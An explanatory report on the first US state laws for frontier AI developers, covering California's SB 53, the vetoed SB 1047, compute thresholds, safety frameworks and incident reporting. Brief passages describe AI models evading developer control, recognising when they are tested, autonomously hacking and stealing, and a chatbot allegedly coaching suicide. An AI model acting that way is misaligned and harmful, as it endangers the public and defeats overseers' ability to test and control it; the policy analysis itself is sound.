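# The First US State Laws on Frontier AI: Disclosure, Incident Reporting, Whistleblower Protection and Independent Audits

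## What AI companies disclosed before any state required it

Between September 2025 and September 2026, California, New York, Connecticut and Illinois enacted the first US state laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In May 2026, Connecticut added protection for AI company employees who report dangers. In July, Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires a yearly outside audit. Depending on the state, companies must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and not punish staff who report dangers.

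From 2023 on, the leading AI developers voluntarily published safety plans and test results, and the state laws largely made these practices mandatory. The argument for requiring them was that companies had followed them unevenly.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

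During training, a model processes a huge body of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

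Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for that. The proxy rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models make fewer prediction errors as their training compute grows. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, including capability for harm. Heim and Koessler add practical reasons for using compute. A company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is cheap to calculate, a cloud provider can check it, and because compute is expensive, the threshold spares small firms. They treat the threshold as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, not as a measure of danger. Tests of the model itself then determine which safeguards it needs.

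The 10^26 compute threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training models above it had to notify the federal government, share the results of adversarial testing and report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters). The European Union set its own threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. Biden's order was in effect only until January 2025 (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 in the database behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. The states thus adopted a threshold that almost no known model had reached. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

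*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, recommends against using training compute alone to decide which models a law covers. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and training compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. Developers also increasingly use compute at inference, when the model is answering, by letting it reason longer or try many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the system uses more compute at inference, and no existing threshold imposes duties based on inference compute. A model could therefore match a regulated one in capability and still fall outside the law.

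Many developers do not disclose how much compute they use to train their models, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26 operations, within a range of roughly 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. An outsider could not have told whether that model exceeded the 10^26 threshold. *The California Report* warns, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many conclude that it does not.

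Most of the duties in the state laws apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The California experts had also cautioned against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build a hugely influential model. They gave China's DeepSeek as an example.

### What the companies promised

A developer sets out its general promises in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to stronger security and tighter release controls once a model reaches one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this pattern in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas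 of capability, one of them biological and chemical. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to explain how it built and tested the model. Each card covers a single release, while the framework sets out the general plan. Some cards also report tests by outsiders, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before and after release.

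Companies made two sets of public promises to continue these disclosures, neither of which included a penalty. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and other leading developers pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The UK government, a co-host, called the commitments a world first. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

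### How they kept the promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it led competitors "by meaningful margins". Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers then signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments and that the UK institute and other outside testers had examined the Gemini 2.5 models.

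Part of the dispute was over when a model counts as deployed. Google had first released the model as a "preview" and promised the full technical report for the final version, but the lawmakers wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. A similar problem of definition arose with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. OpenAI published no safety report for it, saying that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Each company was free to define what triggered its duty to report. A compute threshold removes some of that freedom, but in this case it would have shifted the argument to GPT-4.1's training compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Epoch AI could only guess that it had passed 10^25 FLOP.

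Companies could also change their commitments. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line. The Decoder noted that OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if overall risk did not increase, and that the company also announced new public reports on its safeguards. A company that publishes its exceptions is easier to hold to account than one that keeps them secret. But the clause made OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor, and OpenAI could add it without anyone's consent.

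An annual index covers more of the industry than these three episodes from one spring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the index, in which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the team changed its criteria and added four companies that all landed in the bottom half. Those changes are a less likely explanation for Meta's drop from 60 to 31, because Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, a spread that the researchers attribute to how much each company chose to care about transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 percent in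 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The index covers many subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as energy use and the sources of training data. On the subjects closest to the state laws, *The California Report* gives averages from the 2024 edition of 47 percent for disclosure about risks and 31 percent for disclosure about what companies did to reduce them.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The findings appear in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

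### Evaluations and audits

Outside scrutiny of an AI company can take the form of a third-party evaluation or a compliance audit. In a third-party evaluation, people from outside the company test a model's capabilities or safeguards. They might test whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or whether a clever prompt gets around its refusals. They need access to the model, preferably before release and without the usual filters. A compliance audit checks whether the company does what the law and its own framework require. An auditor would ask whether the company ran the pathogen test it had promised, whether it did so before the release date, and who approved the result. The auditor needs documents and interviews, and could do much of the work without using the model.

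A good result in an audit is weak evidence of a good result in an evaluation, and vice versa. A company with a weak framework can do everything it promised and pass its audit even if its model is dangerous and already on the market. A company can also skip many of the steps it published and still release a harmless model. People still confuse the two terms, and some who commented on the draft of *The California Report* called evaluations "audits".

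Before the state laws, evaluation was patchy and compliance audits had barely begun. The California experts wanted companies to disclose how much time and access outside testers received, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. Many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so independent researchers risked a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. Illinois later chose to require audits, with a bill that provides for independent verification that companies follow their own safety commitments, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

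### What states could already do

A state has considerable power over AI companies even without a frontier law. Its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue under general consumer-protection law. Florida's did so in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of using deceptive practices when it launched ChatGPT. The attorney general also enforces many of the state's AI statutes, which requires staff who understand the technology. California's attorney general announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). State agencies can issue rules or guidance in the fields they supervise. In May 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services warned the firms it regulates about models that find software flaws quickly. The Illinois Department of Human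 Rights proposed that employers tell workers when AI plays a part in hiring or discipline. A legislature can also give an existing agency new duties, as California did when it chose its emergency services office, Cal OES, to receive AI incident reports. A state can use employment law to forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report a danger, even if those employees have signed secrecy agreements. Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption.

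States had used these powers to regulate AI before 2025, but for a different class of harm. The earlier laws protect individuals from everyday harms, such as being misled by a chatbot or denied a loan by software without explanation. SB 53 and its successors deal with rare events on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A bank that uses a simple scoring program can be subject to the earlier laws but not to SB 53 or its successors.

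Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires businesses to tell customers, if asked, that they are dealing with generative AI, and requires some licensed professionals to say so unprompted. Utah's legislature narrowed those duties in 2025. California's AB 2013, also from 2024, requires developers to publish information about their models' training data. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

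Colorado went furthest, but it replaced its law before it took effect. SB 24-205, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) call the first comprehensive state AI statute, imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems and required yearly impact assessments. On May 14, 2026, weeks before the start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops both requirements. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated tools in decisions on matters such as hiring, lending or housing must notify the people concerned and offer an explanation and an appeal when the decision goes against them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. As of June 2026, a court order in a lawsuit by xAI had put enforcement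 on hold, and the attorney general still had to write the rules.

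## 2024 to mid-2025: a vetoed safety bill and the expert case for transparency

California first tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It went well beyond disclosure and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. Wiener drew on their advice for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

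### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing on the later bill. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the bill as requiring the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that this duty applied to models the company directly controlled. It would not have required a company to recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

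Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The developer would then have had to make reasonable efforts to add safeguards, and could not have released the model if the risk remained unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. The public would have seen redacted records, and the attorney general could have demanded the full ones. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, and employees could have reported violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner.

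A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model.

The bill would have made developers liable if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

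### The argument over the bill and the veto

Supporters argued mainly that the law was needed before a catastrophe occurred. In statements published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said that catastrophic threats from AI may materialize quickly. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". If the first dangerous release could kill many people, a law that responds only to proven harm comes too late. Competition can't be relied on to make companies careful enough either, because a company bears the whole cost of delaying a product but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have used penalties to enforce a promise similar to the one AI companies had made in Seoul that May.

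Many in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, including OpenAI. Their best argument was that nobody knew how to measure an unreasonable risk. Even in June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". A developer could have run every known test and still not known whether it was allowed to release its model. Courts can draw on decades of professional practice to judge whether a doctor or engineer acted reasonably, but AI developers had only a few years of it. Opponents also worried that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their models. Outsiders can retrain a model once its developer publishes the weights, and in 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce was still asking for a clear statement that the original developer would not be responsible for their changes.

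Newsom (2024) objected mostly to which models the bill covered. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and where companies use it. A large system would have faced strict standards even when it performed basic functions.

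The point about settings applies better to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones. A bank takes more risk when it uses a model to judge loans than to draft emails, but a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person gets access to it. The point about small models is stronger, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than to veto a bill that covers the largest. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold and differed mainly in how much it required of developers.

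Newsom's veto message left open the possibility of state regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His condition was that any such approach be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

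### What the experts advised

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group that was to supply this evidence. It published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. The group took no position on any particular bill.

The expert case for transparency began from what an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or acting too late. The evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams and biased decisions. It was growing but incomplete for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI, and experts' predictions of when harm would occur ranged from within months to decades away.

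The group's answer was "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce the information that later rules will need. It also argued that governments can learn from simulations, tests and comparable cases as well as from harms that have already happened. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The group said policymakers should focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

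The group's account of events since the veto shows how much this approach depends on disclosure. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both facts came from system cards the companies published voluntarily. The group also cited evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so even an honestly reported result could understate the danger.

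For comparison, the group turned to older industries:

- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and weak security became part of the foundations. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted its creator, but the weaknesses remained. The group concluded that early choices are hard to undo.
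- **Tobacco.** Companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. Much of the companies' own evidence came out only through lawsuits, which they settled in 1998 for an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.
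- **Oil.** A study for the American Petroleum Institute warned in 1968 that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming fairly accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. The group argued that outside assessment could have given governments the evidence to act.

The group said it was not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers. The analogies have another weakness as evidence for disclosure. The US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer by 1964, so the country's slow response afterward was a failure to act on public knowledge as well as a failure to obtain it. The group's three examples of successful regulation (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) are all prescriptive. The government reviews a pesticide's safety, sets the height of stairs or requires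 carmakers to install belts. These examples show that rules can save lives without ruining an industry, which supports a bill like SB 1047 at least as well as one like SB 53. All the group's cases also involved real dangers, whereas a fairer sample would include technologies whose feared harms never came.

The practical recommendations have four parts. The experts wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire training data, assess and reduce risks, protect model weights, and test before release, and about where people use their models. Major developers scored an average of 15 percent on that last topic in the 2024 transparency index. The experts generally preferred publication to confidential filing, because journalists, academics and private citizens often notice harms before officials do. They made exceptions for details that could help an attacker and for trade secrets, which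 companies could give to the government alone. They also noted that, on constitutional grounds, courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial than ones that force a company to publish subjective judgments.

Adverse event reporting would cover what happens after release. In medicine and aviation, official systems collect reports of injuries, malfunctions and near misses, which can reveal patterns across cases that each look minor. NASA runs a confidential system for aviation. To build a reporting system for AI, a state must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file and who receives the information. The group recommended requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily.

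The group noted that many existing whistleblower protections cover only employees who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law, so an employee who reports the breach may not be protected. The group suggested that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. It also raised the question of whether to cover contractors, which would increase both accountability and cost.

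Finally, the group called for third-party risk assessment, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. Outside researchers outnumber any company's safety team, bring a wider range of backgrounds, and have less reason to please the developer. The group wanted legal protection for this research. It also wanted a system for passing on the findings, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

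### The case for starting with disclosure, and its limits

There is a good case for requiring disclosure before setting safety standards. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use, so publishing it takes little extra work. A mistaken disclosure rule is also easier to correct than a mistaken safety standard, because companies may have built their products around the standard. Such mistakes were likely because the technology was changing quickly. In the months after the veto, much of the progress came from compute used at inference, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. SB 1047 would have let a board update the definition of a covered model, but the bill's critics would have had to trust that board.

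Disclosure also protects careful companies from some competitive pressure. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, developers could have growing incentives to cut their safety and disclosure programs to compete. OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky system, which suggests that the worry was realistic.

But publication alone changes little unless someone can check a company's statements and someone has a reason and the power to act on them. An outsider who compares a safety framework with a system card can notice that a promised test is missing, but cannot tell whether the company ran the reported test properly or left out a worse result. A ban on false statements helps only if an employee, an auditor or an investigator can discover them. The experts described transparency as a means rather than an end, warned that it is often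 insufficient without verification, and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

Customers are unlikely to supply the necessary pressure. Smokers who read a warning can protect themselves by quitting, but a person who stops using a chatbot gets almost no protection from an engineered pandemic. The group itself noted that people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The pressure must therefore come mainly from the state, which can enforce the disclosure law or pass a stricter one. For this reason, the group recommended a concrete plan for using the disclosed information in later decisions. SB 53 as passed contains little of such a plan. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but no finding automatically triggers a stricter duty.

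Letting the state fine a company for breaking its own framework also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. In July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups made a related complaint, that a developer should not be bound to a safeguard in its published protocol if a better one becomes available. That is a fair point, but a framework loose enough to allow any change is very hard to violate. The disclosure approach therefore needs someone to judge whether a company's promises are clear enough to test, a job that SB 53 gave to an auditor for about two months.

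### How SB 53 changed in 2025

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, before the bill contained any of its main disclosure duties. The Assembly added them later, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). A July 8 draft required large developers to publish a safety protocol, issue a report with each new model and tell the attorney general about serious incidents. It defined large developers by training compute alone and did not require audits.

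The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the $100 million revenue threshold and the audits on July 16, and Wiener agreed. The committee chose the threshold to spare smaller startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. It proposed the audits in line with the experts' call for verification, adding that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams.

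From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially followed its safety protocol, and listed any passages of the protocol too unclear to judge compliance. The company would have had to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and AI model safety, and would have had 30 days to send the attorney general a summary. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors, and it expected the requirement to create demand for them.

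This was a compliance audit, but the committee defended it largely by quoting the experts on third-party evaluation. Their reasoning only partly applied. The experts valued outside researchers partly because there are many of them and they have no contract with the developer, while the bill provided for one auditor, whom the developer would choose and pay. The audit did fit the experts' separate advice that states should make sure companies follow through on their published safety practices.

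The draft of September 5 dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main changes, and what the published letters reveal about their origin, were these:

| Provision | July, with the committee's amendments | September | Who had asked |
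|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | No one named |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | No one named |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | No one named |
| False statements about risk | Forbidden | Forbidden unless reasonable and in good faith | Chamber of Commerce coalition, which wanted a test of intent |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | The same coalition objected to defining contractors as employees |
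| Updates to the definition of a large developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | The same coalition objected to the attorney general's power |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Business groups objected to detailed disclosure in general |

The coalition had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include contractors without calling them employees. The legislature went further and left contractors out of the September text. The committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would lose their protection.

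Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July text would have required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, but the September text required a report only if the theft led to death or injury. The committee's July amendments had also counted the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and the September text removed this. Both changes weakened the bill as a source of evidence, because experts had wanted an incident system so that governments could learn from near misses before anyone was hurt.

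On August 11, OpenAI took its request directly to the governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise, and also asked the state to exempt smaller developers. The argument about testing is reasonable, since few state agencies have such expertise. But read literally, the proposal would have counted a company as compliant for signing a code, even if the company didn't follow it.

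Lehane mentioned neither SB 53 nor audits, so his letter is not evidence that OpenAI had the audit clause removed. The trade groups' July letters are not evidence of this either, because they responded to a draft that did not yet contain the clause. The September text partly met OpenAI's main request by letting Cal OES accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, provided they were at least as strict. It made no such allowance for the European code.

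The changes did not win over the bill's main opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill changed further, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the new text. The Chamber and its allies quoted the experts' warning against judging developers by size, which the higher revenue threshold had made more relevant. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

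The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12, by 45 votes to 7. The state's Department of Justice had estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and enforce the law, and said it could not absorb the cost. That estimate assumed that the attorney general would receive the incident reports, but the September text gave that job to Cal OES. California dropped the outside auditors who would have checked companies' compliance, leaving more of that work to public agencies. Illinois revived the idea of outside auditors in July 2026.

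## September 2025: what California requires developers to publish

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and described it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the law concerns what developers must publish. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its general plan for handling catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework.

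Developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers. If the legislature provides funding, the law creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. It also overrides city and county rules on the same subject made since the start of 2025.

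### Who must publish

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The count of computing operations includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in later training therefore crosses the 10^26 threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. A small lab inside a big corporation therefore counts as large, even if an independent startup with an equally powerful model does not. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that passes $500 million in March does not take on the heavier duties until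 the following January.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models were above the compute threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, even though a US government testing center had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

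### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework and the risk sections of the transparency report deal only with catastrophic risk. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

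- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes some risks whatever their scale. A developer need not count lawful federal government activity, a fall in the value of shares, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also need not count information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. That exclusion follows the California experts' advice to look at marginal risk, but it doesn't apply if the only other source is another foundation model, such as the one behind a rival's chatbot.

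Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into well-defended networks unaided. A customer tells the model to make money and leaves it running over a weekend, and the model breaks into a payments company and steals $1.2 billion. The risk of such a theft is a catastrophic risk because the tests made it foreseeable, the model acted without oversight, and a single incident cost more than $1 billion. The definition covers the risk rather than the event, so the developer's framework has to address it before any theft happens.

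If a human hacker uses the same model to steal the same sum, but picks the target and approves each step, the theft probably falls outside the definition. The crime is not autonomous because the hacker supervises it, the attack involves none of the listed weapons, and the model is doing what its user wants. A lawyer would have to strain the definition to argue that a hacker who tricks a model past its safeguards has made it evade its developer's control.

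The distinction is hard to justify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the definition partly by arguing that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can now write the malicious code. That concern applies to an unskilled criminal who directs a model as well as to a model that acts alone.

The high thresholds for deaths and damage also exclude many smaller harms. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the hack that OpenAI's models carried out in the summer of 2026.

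Other critics think the legislature chose the wrong harms. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reported complaints that the definition leaves out environmental damage, disinformation, sexism and racism. The law also does not apply to the systems governments use to score people, which can lead to denied services or fraud accusations. These harms are much more common than a $1 billion theft by an AI model.

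The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up case by case. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They alleged, among other things, that it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. Even if more than 50 people had died this way, each death would probably count as a separate incident.

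The narrow definition has a reasonable defense. Everyday harms such as discrimination depend heavily on who uses a model and for what, so laws aimed at the businesses that use AI address them better. But this defense depends on those laws being strong, and by May 2026 Colorado had cut back the most ambitious of them. The critics' complaint is stronger as a criticism of the states' AI laws as a whole than of SB 53.

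### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish its framework prominently on its website and describe in it how the company approaches ten matters. The company makes nearly all the important decisions itself:

| What the framework must describe | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely |
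| The thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
| The safeguards it applies in light of those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company | Which result, if any, would stop it |
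| How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to ask, and how much access to give them |
| When it will update the framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | What triggers either |
| How it secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering | The level of security |
| How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | What the response will be |
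| The internal governance that makes sure all this happens | Who is in charge |
| How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight | How much risk to accept |

The law lists what companies must address but doesn't set a level of safety they must meet. One company could promise to hold back any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Another could set its threshold at models that guide a novice through the whole process, and promise only extra monitoring for models that reach it. Both would have described their thresholds and safeguards, but the second could release models that the first would hold back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

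Regulators in older industries often set an acceptable level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI companies' frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, and finds that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a fatal accident in a year. SB 53 does not require such thresholds, and they would be hard to set because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a given model will contribute to a pandemic.

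The first item in the table could eventually make the law stricter without an amendment. If a standards body or the industry agrees on how to test for biological risk, each company will have to describe publicly how it incorporates that standard. A company could still follow the standard only in part, but it would have to say so in a document that its critics will read.

The legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough. It wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law's duties include no general requirement to do so. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. Stanford Law School's *California’s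 “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment.

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI, for example, would have to justify a change as important as its 2025 clause about less careful rivals.

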